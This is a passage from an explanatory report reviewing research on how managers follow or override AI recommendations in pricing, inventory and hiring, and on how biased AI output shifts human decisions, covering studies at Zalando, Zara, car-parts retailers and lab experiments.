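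Public summaries have tended to omit that the effect was found only in this subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by four of the researchers, gives the fall as 18% and attributes it to a study of more than 1,200 managers. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also presents the effect as general. Among managers whose organisations had no AI agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label made no significant difference, and their reviews were if anything slightly better with it. Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where people already take the idea of an AI employee seriously. If so, the label will affect more managers as the practice spreads, but repeating the experiment in firms that have recently adopted the practice would give a much better basis for that forecast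 than the present subgroup does.

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the requests for a second review were "passing the buck". The draft suggests a kinder reading. Managers earned money for requesting a second review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost money for requesting one if they had found most of them. In the subgroup, managers with the "AI employee" label made the choice that suited their own performance about 17 percentage points more often than managers with the "AI tool" label. They had checked badly, so they were right to request a second review. In a firm, though, the second reviewer would see the same name on the document and might feel no more responsible for it than the first.

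## When people follow or override AI on prices, stock and forecasts

A planner who receives an AI forecast can accept it, replace it with her own number, or settle somewhere in between. Firms record these choices and their subsequent sales, and a few have let researchers randomly block or allow overrides. The field evidence is therefore better here than for most work with AI, and some of it measures profit.

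### Too much trust and too little trust can be the same error

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a consumer electronics company that installed software to help its experts manage inventory. A year later, the experts were overriding more than 80% of its recommendations. They may have given good advice too little weight, which is known as algorithm aversion, or the software may have been poor. The paper also cites experiments in which algorithm aversion was stronger when the outcome was more uncertain or the task more subjective, and weaker when people could make small changes to the algorithm's output.

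In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People can still be averse to algorithms in the sense of giving their advice less weight than it deserves. For example, a planner might move 30% of the way towards a colleague's forecast and 50% of the way towards an algorithm's, when the algorithm is accurate enough to justify 80%.

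A planner can also trust the AI too much on one order and too little on the next without changing how much she trusts it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call the habit that produces this result naive advice weighting. People take an average of the two forecasts:

final forecast = w × AI's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and people keep it roughly constant whether or not they know something that is missing from the AI's inputs.

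Suppose the AI forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products, and the planner forecasts 160 for each. She knows of a promotion for the first product missing from the AI's data, and demand turns out to be 160. She has only a hunch about the second, and demand turns out to be 100.

| Weight on the AI (*w*) | Final forecast | Error on the promoted product | Error on the hunch | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
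| 0.2 | 148 | 12 | 48 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 112 | 48 | 12 | 30 |
| 0 for the promotion, 1 for the hunch | 160 and 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *w* = 0.5, she appears to show automation bias on the first product and algorithm aversion on the second. If her boss persuades her to trust the AI more, her error shrinks on the hunch and grows on the promotion, and the average stays at 30. A higher weight would help if hunches were more common than real information, but no fixed weight gets both orders right.

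Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which people forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to give those predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and their error fell by 25%. A planner who sees that the inputs are past sales, price and season can tell that the algorithm hasn't accounted for her promotion. If the inputs include promotions, she knows that raising the forecast would probably count hers twice.

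The third experiment discouraged people from averaging and steered them towards departing from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%. Averaging uses such information poorly because a person's forecast usually contains other things too. The planner's 160 might consist of 110 sales in an ordinary week plus 50 from the promotion. If the AI is better at ordinary weeks and puts them at 100, the best forecast is 150, which is the AI's figure plus her 50. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends asking people for that adjustment instead of a full forecast, and shows mathematically that this leads to more accurate predictions because people's judgments contain random error.

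Two other experiments suggest the same. In *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?*, people who could freely choose how much weight to give an AI's predictions stayed close to their first choice. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, messages about cases outside the range of the AI's training data brought people's predictions 49% closer to the best possible ones. But researchers can make sure that some of what people know in an experiment is useful, while a planner at work has to decide whether a rumour about a competitor is private information or a hunch. Field studies are needed to show how well people do that.

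### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

The largest such study took place at Zalando, a European online fashion shop with more than 50 million customers. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, describe two experiments there that together covered about 700,000 products. (Three of the four researchers worked for the company.)

Each week, software forecasts how many of each product would sell in each country at 15 possible discounts. An algorithm then chooses a discount between 0% and 70% to give the highest profit consistent with a revenue target. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's price, but only with a lower one. During the study, these overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

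A category manager may notice that a style is going out of fashion before the sales data show it. But managers at Zalando always gave a product the same discount in every country, because they had too many products and markets to treat separately. If a coat needs 40% off in Spain and nothing off in Finland, a manager who sets 30% everywhere discounts it too little in Spain and too much in Finland. Some managers also said they distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it worked.

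In the first experiment, the researchers used the company's forecasts to predict how each override would change the profit margin, and selected the half with the worst predicted effects. They blocked a random selection of these overrides for 15 days without telling the managers. In the second experiment, which lasted 13 days, they blocked both good and bad overrides. The results below compare products with blocked overrides to similar products whose overrides went ahead.

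| | Only overrides predicted to be poor | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | about 33,000 | about 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Effect of blocking on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant change |

Profit can more than triple while revenue falls by 60% only if the discounted goods were earning very little profit before. The effects in the second experiment apply where managers had intervened, which was only about 7% of the product and country combinations. Blocking therefore had no significant effect on revenue or profit across the whole range.

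The average result in the second experiment combines different effects for good and bad overrides. When Huelden and colleagues split the overrides by predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the increase was not statistically significant. The company could therefore do better by screening overrides than by accepting or refusing all of them, although the researchers did not test such a screen. Screening would also block some good overrides, because the prediction can't include what only the manager knows.

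It is a little surprising that the firm's forecasts could identify the profitable overrides. If managers added value only through private information, forecasts made without it should be a poor guide to which overrides are profitable. Huelden and colleagues suggest that safety limits partly explain this. For example, a limit may stop the algorithm from changing a price too much in one week, while a manager is free to do so. When the forecasts also support a deep discount, the manager's override gets the firm past a limit that was too strict in that case. A firm that found this happening often could loosen the limit.

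Two weeks is also a short time in fashion. Managers often discount a product because they think the company has too much of it, and goods left unsold in October may need a deeper discount in December. If they do, the experiments overstate the profit from blocking, at least for products with a lot of stock left.

### Correcting a forecast or changing the order

Two field experiments in the car-parts trade had opposite results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), found that profit fell by 5.77% when merchants, who manage the product range, overrode a retailer's data-driven tool. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, by the same two researchers and Steele (2025), found that merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

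The contrast may be partly due to what the merchants were allowed to change. In the 2020 experiment they overrode the tool's decision. In the later one they adjusted the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which still calculated how much to stock. For example, a merchant may know that a popular car is about to come out of warranty, so its owners will start buying parts from ordinary shops. She can raise the demand forecast, but she is probably no better than the algorithm at weighing the cost of an unsold part against the cost of a lost sale. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment compared the two kinds of override.

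Overrides helped with new products in both experiments. In the 2020 experiment, they lowered profit on mature and declining products but raised it on growing ones. In the later experiment, 521 of the 17,476 products were in their growth stage. The merchants' adjustments reduced the average squared forecast error on these products by about 60%, according to Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix. The error hardly changed on established products.

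The appendix also gives a condition for when private information is worth using. If the AI's forecast misses true demand by an error ε, and the merchant changes the forecast by an amount η, the variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds its own noise, var(η). The covariance between forecast errors and adjustments, cov(ε, η), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments reduce the overall noise only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ × var(η).

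For example, suppose the AI's forecast is always wrong by 20 units, too high as often as too low, and the merchant always changes it by 20. When she picks the right direction, the squared error falls from 400 to 0. When she picks the wrong one, it rises from 400 to 1,600. One bad adjustment cancels out three good ones, so she has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve the forecasts. If she changes them by only 10, the threshold is 62.5%. A merchant who is right 60% of the time has some private information, but would still make these forecasts worse by adjusting them by either amount.

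The merchants in the experiment met the condition. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance of the error, but the covariance term subtracted 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770. The average adjustment was close to zero, which suggests the merchants were responding to particular products and not just correcting a forecast that was always too high or too low.

The 10% of products with the highest gross margin brought in 62% of the total margin and about two thirds of the profit gain from merchants' forecast adjustments. The top 30% accounted for slightly more than the whole gain, because adjustments reduced profit on some low-margin products. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecast almost as often for the low-margin half (79%) as for the high-margin half (82%). They made bigger changes for high-margin products, and Kesavan and colleagues treat a high margin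 as a reason for merchants to take more care.

A better forecast does not always mean more profit. Adjustments raised profit more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, although they improved forecast accuracy no more for the large suppliers. Accuracy and profit can diverge partly because some errors cost more than others. A shop that runs ten units short of a part that earns €50 each loses €500, while a shop that runs a hundred units short of a part that earns €1 each loses €100. A firm that judges its planners only by forecast accuracy would push them to focus on the second part.

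### Unchanged hotel prices and early markdowns at Zara

People can depart from an AI's advice without objecting to it. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels whose managers received millions of price recommendations. A recommended price took effect only if a manager entered it. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* explains that the managers found it hard to keep up with the recommendations, so many prices stayed unchanged. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* uses these delays to estimate how sensitive guests are to price. When a price changes some time after demand has, it compares bookings before and after the price change.

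The hotels' prices differed from the software's recommendations in many cases, often because managers had not got round to changing them. Someone who only counted the mismatches might conclude that managers distrusted the software. Explaining how the software works might reduce distrust, but it would give managers who are short of time even more to read.

The effort of changing a price also creates a conflict between the manager and the software. Suppose demand rises and the best price for a room goes from €100 to €120. The manager has hundreds of prices to watch, so she acts only on differences of at least €30. She would leave the price at €100 if the software recommended €120, but change it if the software recommended €135. In Garcia and colleagues' model, software designed only to find the most profitable price therefore recommends larger price changes than are best. A manager who understands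 this can no longer tell the best price from the recommendation, and the hotel ends up with worse prices even though she has made no mistake.

In a 2022 presentation, Garcia and colleagues described the managers as having sizeable private information that the software lacked, but found that it did not lead to better decisions. This may be because managers who rarely change prices have few chances to use what they know. The arrangement the researchers studied may be disappearing. Hospitality Net's *Revenue managers used to set the price. Now they read it* reported in June 2026 that hotel pricing now runs largely without human decisions, but it is a trade-press opinion piece, and the survey it cites comes from a company that sells pricing software.

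Managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, did change prices, but they focused on the wrong figure. Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country sets the prices and can lower them during the sale but not raise them. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended markdowns increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced the software more widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that they lowered prices that the software recommended leaving alone, or cut prices further than it recommended.

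Managers were used to weekly stock reports and tried to clear stock quickly, whereas the software was designed to maximise revenue over the whole sale. Suppose a shop has 100 jackets and a ten-week sale. At €50 it sells 8 a week, and at €30 it sells 25 a week.

| Plan | Jackets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to €30 at once | 100, within four weeks | €3,000 |
| Stay at €50 throughout | 80 | €4,000 |
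| €50 for eight weeks, then €30 | 100 | €4,280 |

A manager who looks at the stock report after four weeks will think the first plan is best, because it has cleared all the jackets, while the third plan has left 68 in the shop. Prices cannot go back up, so a manager who cuts them too early cannot correct the mistake later in the sale.

Data from seven sales campaigns fit this account. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week the stock would take to sell was associated with a 2.3% higher probability that the manager would deviate from the recommendation, and with deviations that were 10.8% larger. Each additional pricing decision that managers in these countries had to make was associated with a 6.8% higher probability of deviating, perhaps because busy managers fell back on their old rule of thumb. Managers of franchised shops, if anything, followed the software more when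 they were busy.

Zara then added the revenue measure that the software was maximising to the screen, but managers did not follow the recommendations significantly more often. Later it added a reference point to help managers tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. Managers who deviated more earned less revenue, according to IESE Insight, but they may have had harder markets or less popular stock. Zara's evidence on what managers were thinking about is stronger than Zalando's, but it is less reliable on profit because overrides were not assigned at random.

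### An ordering game with a language model

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that could read product descriptions and explain its recommendations in words, which the software at Zalando, Zara and the car-parts retailers could not do. They had 69 participants play an ordering game in a classroom, using demand data from three real products. In each period a player decided how many units to order, earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold units. Orders took time to arrive and occasionally never came.

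A standard formula from operations research, the mathematical study of such decisions, supplied the first recommendation. In some rounds, a language model then used the formula's figure, the product description and the calendar to produce its own recommendation. Each participant played once in each of three ways, and the researchers randomly matched products to the three ways. The scores measure profit on a common scale.

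| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model with the formula, no person | 0.482 |
| Language model with the formula, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

People who saw the language model's recommendation and made the final decision did better than the AI alone and better than people who had only the formula. Most experiments do not find this effect, which is called complementarity. People helped most when the model's reasoning was wrong, for instance when it failed to account for a lost order. A system that still counts a lost shipment as stock on its way will order too little until someone notices.

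An average could rise in this way without any individual outperforming the AI, if weak players copied it and strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues could not check this directly, because nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so they compared the two groups. Suppose 60% of the people who have the AI score above some level that the AI alone does not reach, and only 20% of similar people without it do so. Then at least 40% must be doing better with the AI than either they or the AI would do alone. With this method they estimated that at least 30% to 60% of participants gained from the combination, depending on the product.

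People who could advise the model every few periods but could not change an order added nothing, averaging slightly below the AI alone. This fits the idea that people were useful because they caught particular mistakes as orders were placed, which general advice cannot do as well.

These results come from a classroom game with three products. A player had one product to think about and time to read the model's reasoning, whereas a planner may have to approve several hundred orders in a morning. The game also showed players the true demand even after they ran out of stock, which a real shop's sales records do not show. Newer language models may make fewer of the mistakes that the players caught.

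### When overrides add value

Planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate and less biased for just over half of the products in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, in which Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. When planners raised a forecast they were more likely to make it worse, and when they lowered one they usually improved it, especially if the change was large. A 2009 study of four companies by Fildes and colleagues, which Baek and colleagues cite, found that small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and large ones to improve it. Planners usually have a specific reason for halving a forecast, such as the loss of a big customer, but they may only be tinkering when they add 3%.

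Overriding an algorithm helps most clearly when people have information that it lacks. Packers in Alibaba's warehouses received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to fill it, and departed from them for 5.8% of packages. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes packers who could see a better solution than the algorithm's from those who found the instructions too difficult or did not want to follow them. Overall, the departures slowed packing. The researchers then trained a new algorithm to predict when a packer would switch to a larger box and adjust the instructions in advance. In a randomised experiment, packers switched boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages instead of 29.5%, and packed the targeted packages 4.5% faster.

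People can also add value by noticing when the AI's output does not make sense. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment on loan applications by another team led by Wang (2025). Evaluators and an algorithm together did better than either did alone, and the gain was largest when evaluators overrode the algorithm because its output contained contradictions. Evaluators need to know enough about lending to recognise a contradiction, but they don't need private information about the applicant.

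Judgment is also more valuable where the AI has little data to learn from. That would explain why the car-parts merchants did well on growing products. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues report a similar pattern at a car-parts retailer with nearly half a million parts, of which an average shop can hold about 25,000. A model recommended which parts each shop should carry, and managers overrode it about 48% of the time. Roughly four out of five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. Managers did better with new parts and parts with volatile demand, where they anticipated changes in sales better than the model did.

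However, volatile demand is not always a good reason to involve a person. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People improved the AI's forecasts most for long-range forecasts with low uncertainty, and least for short-range forecasts with high uncertainty. The two results may differ because demand can be uncertain for different reasons. If a product is new, someone who knows the trade may be able to compare it with an older one. If sales vary randomly from week to week, that person has no more information than the AI, and their adjustments only add noise. The results may also differ because decisions about which parts a shop should carry probably cover a longer period than next week's forecast.

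Even well-informed people will make bad overrides when they are trying to please somebody else. Choi and colleagues studied shops owned by the retailer and shops owned independently, and managers overrode the model about equally often for both. Only 7% of the overrides for the retailer's own shops reduced the recommended stock, compared with 37% for the independent shops. Managers said that the independent owners worried more about cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. The managers went along with these owners and often left out parts that would probably have sold. Showing the managers which inputs the model used would not have helped, because they were not trying to produce the best forecast.

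## How biased AI output shifts human decisions

Random errors partly cancel out over a thousand orders or job applications, but a bias pushes decisions in the same direction. For example, an AI that ranks applicants might place graduates of one college too low. A recruiter who follows the ranking adopts that bias, and if the firm then trains its next system on records of who got an interview, the bias carries over into that system. Each step doesn't always lead to the next, and most studies test only one.

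### One order, uncertain demand

Bias is easiest to measure in a task with a known best answer, such as the newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in operations research. A seller has to place a single order before she knows the demand, and she cannot reorder or return unsold stock.

Suppose the planner is ordering Advent calendars. Each costs €3 and sells for €12, and unsold ones are worthless. Demand could be anything from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. One calendar too few costs her €9 in missed profit and one too many costs her €3, so she should lean towards ordering too many. Her best order covers the whole demand with a probability of

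cost of one too few / (cost of one too few + cost of one too many) = 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75

which here means 75 calendars. If each calendar cost her €9, the ratio would be 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25 and her best order would be 25, although average demand would still be 50.

In experiments, people order too little of the profitable product and too much of the unprofitable one. Schweitzer and Cachon reported this in 2000, and several research groups repeated the experiment for a 2023 replication project with the same result, according to Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. A common explanation is that people start from average demand and don't move far enough away from it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, write this as

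order = average demand + adjustment × (best order − average demand)

A planner who makes 40% of the necessary adjustment orders 60 of the cheap calendars and 40 of the expensive ones.

| Cost of a calendar | Best order | Expected profit | Order with 40% adjustment | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3 | 75 | €337.50 | 60 | €324.00 |
| €9 | 25 | €37.50 | 40 | €24.00 |

The mistake costs her €13.50 in both cases, which is 4% of the profit on the cheap calendars and 36% on the expensive ones. Fear of losing money can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake when every possible order is profitable. They also chase demand, ordering more after a busy day even when one day's demand is unrelated to the next day's.

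### Language models as managers

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human biases. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter in operations. The models showed human-like bias in about half of the tests. For instance, they were overconfident but did not show the sunk cost fallacy, according to *AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS.

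Chen and colleagues asked most questions in a standard form and in two business versions, all reproduced in their *Online Appendix*. In one business version, a manager chooses between two order quantities. The first earns $5,500 if demand is high and $4,500 if it is low, and the second earns $9,000 or $1,000. With even odds both average $5,000, so a model that prefers the first is averse to risk. The researchers then raise the $9,000 to $9,500, which gives the second order the higher average. The owner of one small shop might reasonably still prefer the safer order, but a chain that places thousands of orders should normally choose the second.

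Not every business version of a question matches the original. The standard base-rate question is about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. The inventory version is about a phone with a defect rate of one in 1,000, but here 5% of returned phones turn out to be undamaged, so a returned phone has a 95% chance of being defective. A model that reasoned as in the medical question would get this wrong.

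Those questions were also one-off, whereas a planner orders repeatedly and sees what sells. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small open model LLaMA-8B on the newsvendor problem over many rounds. All three ordered too close to average demand. GPT-4's orders were up to 70% further from the best order than people's are, while GPT-4o's were close to the best order. The models also chased demand more than people do, and the biases persisted even when the researchers supplied the formula for the best order. Liu and colleagues attribute the biases to the models' architecture, but a comparison of three models that differ in many ways cannot establish that.

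Later models did better, though only GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model overcame the newsvendor bias among the five that Zhao and colleagues tested. Both still did poorly on the bullwhip effect, in which small swings in what customers buy grow into larger swings in orders further up the supply chain.

In 2026, Baek and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini through 1,320 ordering problems, separately from their classroom game. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 alone, compared with 0.445 for the standard formula, and 0.538 when given the formula's recommendation and allowed to override it. It beat the formula partly because it responded to sudden changes in demand and used general knowledge, such as the fact that swimwear sells in summer. But the models working alone still responded too weakly to the relative costs of shortages and leftovers, and they sometimes treated noise as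 a shift in demand. All three are the lighter versions of their makers' models, and stronger ones have appeared since. A firm should not assume either that its current system orders like GPT-4 or that the bias has gone.

Liu and colleagues recommend human oversight as a safeguard, but it seems weak against this bias because the planner errs in the same direction as the AI. If the AI recommends 60 calendars and her instinct is also 60, she will see nothing to correct. The people in the classroom game helped by catching lost shipments, where they did not share the model's error.

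### Screening applicants with a biased AI

People may also adopt a bias that they would not have shown on their own. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans screened applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, they saw five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one group.

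Participants did the first round without AI. In the next three, they saw recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided, in random order. The researchers wrote these recommendations and based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. They reversed the direction of this bias for some participants. The results for the better-paid jobs were as follows.

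| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People's choices matched the AI's almost exactly when its bias was moderate, but they resisted a little when its recommendations were completely one-sided. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them in some conditions. When the AI always recommended the non-white candidates for a well-paid job, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

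It is harder to say whether any single participant made a mistake. The four candidates were equally qualified, so someone who used the AI's advice to break a tie did not choose a weaker candidate. The discrimination appears only across many decisions, so a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time cannot notice it. Case-by-case review is therefore poorly suited to catching this type of bias, even when the reviewer is careful.

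In several ways, the task made people easier to sway than real recruitment would. Most participants were not professional recruiters, nobody was hired, and nobody had to work with the people they chose. Real applicants are rarely so evenly matched, and a clear difference in quality would give a recruiter a reason to disagree with the AI. But a recruiter with hundreds of applications may have less than a minute for each, which could make them easier to sway.

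Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more encouraging about people, though it concerns gender. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared candidates recruiters found by searching a CV database, candidates an AI matched, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both sexes than the AI's alone, and fairer still when recruiters deliberated more. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time to deliberate. But recruiters who search on their own form a view before any AI can influence them, so the comparison does not show that they would have resisted a biased list.

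### An error that outlasts the AI

After a firm switches off a biased AI, its staff may keep making the same errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a made-up medical task. Participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common in images of 2,500 cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. People without AI rarely made mistakes. A fictitious AI gave correct advice except on images with a 40/60 split, where it was always wrong.

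In the first experiment, 169 students each judged ten of these images. Those with the AI got an average of 2.2 wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, took the AI away partway through or introduced it later.

| Group | Errors on the 40/60 images, first phase | Errors on the 40/60 images, second phase |
|---|---|---|
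| Second experiment: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: no AI throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its error after they stopped using it, but made almost no errors on the other images. They also tended to give the AI's wrong answer for new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never advised them. Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's influence. Noticing its mistakes did not seem to be enough to protect them either, since 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had spotted mistakes in its advice.

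Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again, as the Polish doctors may have done, or they may have learned a wrong rule. The steady error rate in the third experiment and the answers on the new images favour the second explanation. If so, this differs from the skill loss at AccComp, where accountants forgot a step because they no longer performed it. By contrast, a planner whose AI always ordered too little for small shops would have practised making that mistake.

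The participants completed every phase in a single session, so the experiments cannot show whether the error would last for days. They had also learned the correct rule only minutes before they used the AI, and an experienced planner should be harder to mislead. Experts may still be affected, however. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions.

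### From people to AI and back to people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces how a bias passed from people to an AI and back in experiments with 1,401 participants. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

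The researchers suspected that the AI had exaggerated the bias because its training labels were unreliable, so they retrained it on other sets of labels.

| Labels the AI learned from | Labels that were correct | Labels "more sad" | AI's answers "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| Correct labels with a few switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's judgments | 63% | 53% | 65% |
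| Random labels with a slight lean | 50% | 53% | 100% |

The last row shows why this happens. If the faces give no clue to the label, an AI that always answers "more sad" matches 53% of the labels. One that answers "more sad" at random 53% of the time matches 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. Training rewards the AI for matching more labels, so it learns to give the slightly more common answer every time. Past business decisions can be just as unreliable as these labels, for example when two recruiters would have judged the same applicant differently.

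Next, a new group of 50 people judged faces and saw the biased AI's answer after giving their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI, compared with an average of 56.3% while working with it and 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures count only their first answers, so they had started to judge as the AI did rather than copying it. When the researchers replaced the AI with people at both stages, the bias did not grow. An AI's judgments are more consistent than a person's, so their pattern is easier to learn, even if it is wrong.

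Accurate AI output also shifts people's judgments. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points shifted their estimates by only 2 points, less than a tenth of its bias. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally large.

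One experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. After viewing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. Choices did not change significantly in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they tested only one turn of the loop: they did not train a second AI on the judgments of people the first had biased. Judging faces in half a second leaves far more room for influence than reading a sales report. The finding about labels carries over best to business because it depends on how an AI learns, not on the task.

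### Loans where AI reduced the bias

An AI that learns from biased decisions does not always exaggerate the bias. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examines an Asian lending platform whose staff decided by hand who would receive small loans, averaging about $450. The staff favoured women partly out of plain preference, which did not change with experience, and partly because of a belief about how well women repay, which faded as staff saw how a particular borrower had repaid earlier loans.

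The researchers measured fairness as the gap in approval rates between men and women who would repay. If staff approve 60 of 100 such men and 70 of 100 such women, the gap is 10 percentage points. An unbiased process would have no gap. Lenders normally cannot calculate this figure because they never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. But this platform had once approved every applicant for a time, as an experiment, so it had repayment records for everyone.

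In simulations, removing either bias narrowed the gap and raised the platform's profits. Machine-learning models trained on the staff's real, biased decisions also reduced both biases. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises the version published in 2025, even models with no built-in correction for fairness did so. Removing the human bias from the training data could make the models fairer still, though the benefit differed between new and returning applicants. The platform did not use AI at the time, so these results show only what the models would have decided, not how staff would have responded.

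The most likely reason the results differ from the faces experiment is that the AIs learned from different kinds of data. The face model learned to reproduce people's opinions, including their bias. The lending models had records of approved loans, and the staff's opinion of a borrower doesn't change whether she repaid. By the same logic, a hiring AI trained on which applicants managers liked will tend to amplify a shared prejudice, especially if the managers often disagree with one another. An AI trained on how well employees later did their jobs has a better chance of reducing that prejudice, as long as the managers' performance ratings aren't prejudiced too.

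Recorded outcomes help less when the firm has them only for the people it chose. Suppose that 70% of hires from either of two colleges do well. The firm has hired 200 people from the first college and 10 from the second, and by bad luck only 5 of those 10 did well. A result this bad or worse happens about 15% of the time. An AI trained on these records will rate the second college at 50%. If the firm then stops hiring from that college, it will get no new evidence to correct this figure. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes a theoretical paper by Komiyama and Noda in which an unprejudiced firm can underestimate a smaller group in this way indefinitely.

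A lender can more easily discover that it is too generous to one group than that it is too strict, because the unpaid loans appear in its own accounts. To discover that it is too strict, it has to sometimes approve people it would normally reject, and some of them will default.

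## Why supervisors miss AI failures or step in too late

Bias in an AI's shortlists may show only across hundreds of them. Many other AI errors are visible in a single item, such as a €1,900 invoice entered as €19,000, but people approve those too, because such errors are rare and the reviewer may have only a few seconds for each item. When an AI deals with customers live, a supervisor may notice the problem only after the damage is done.

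### Ten errors in 2,000 invoices

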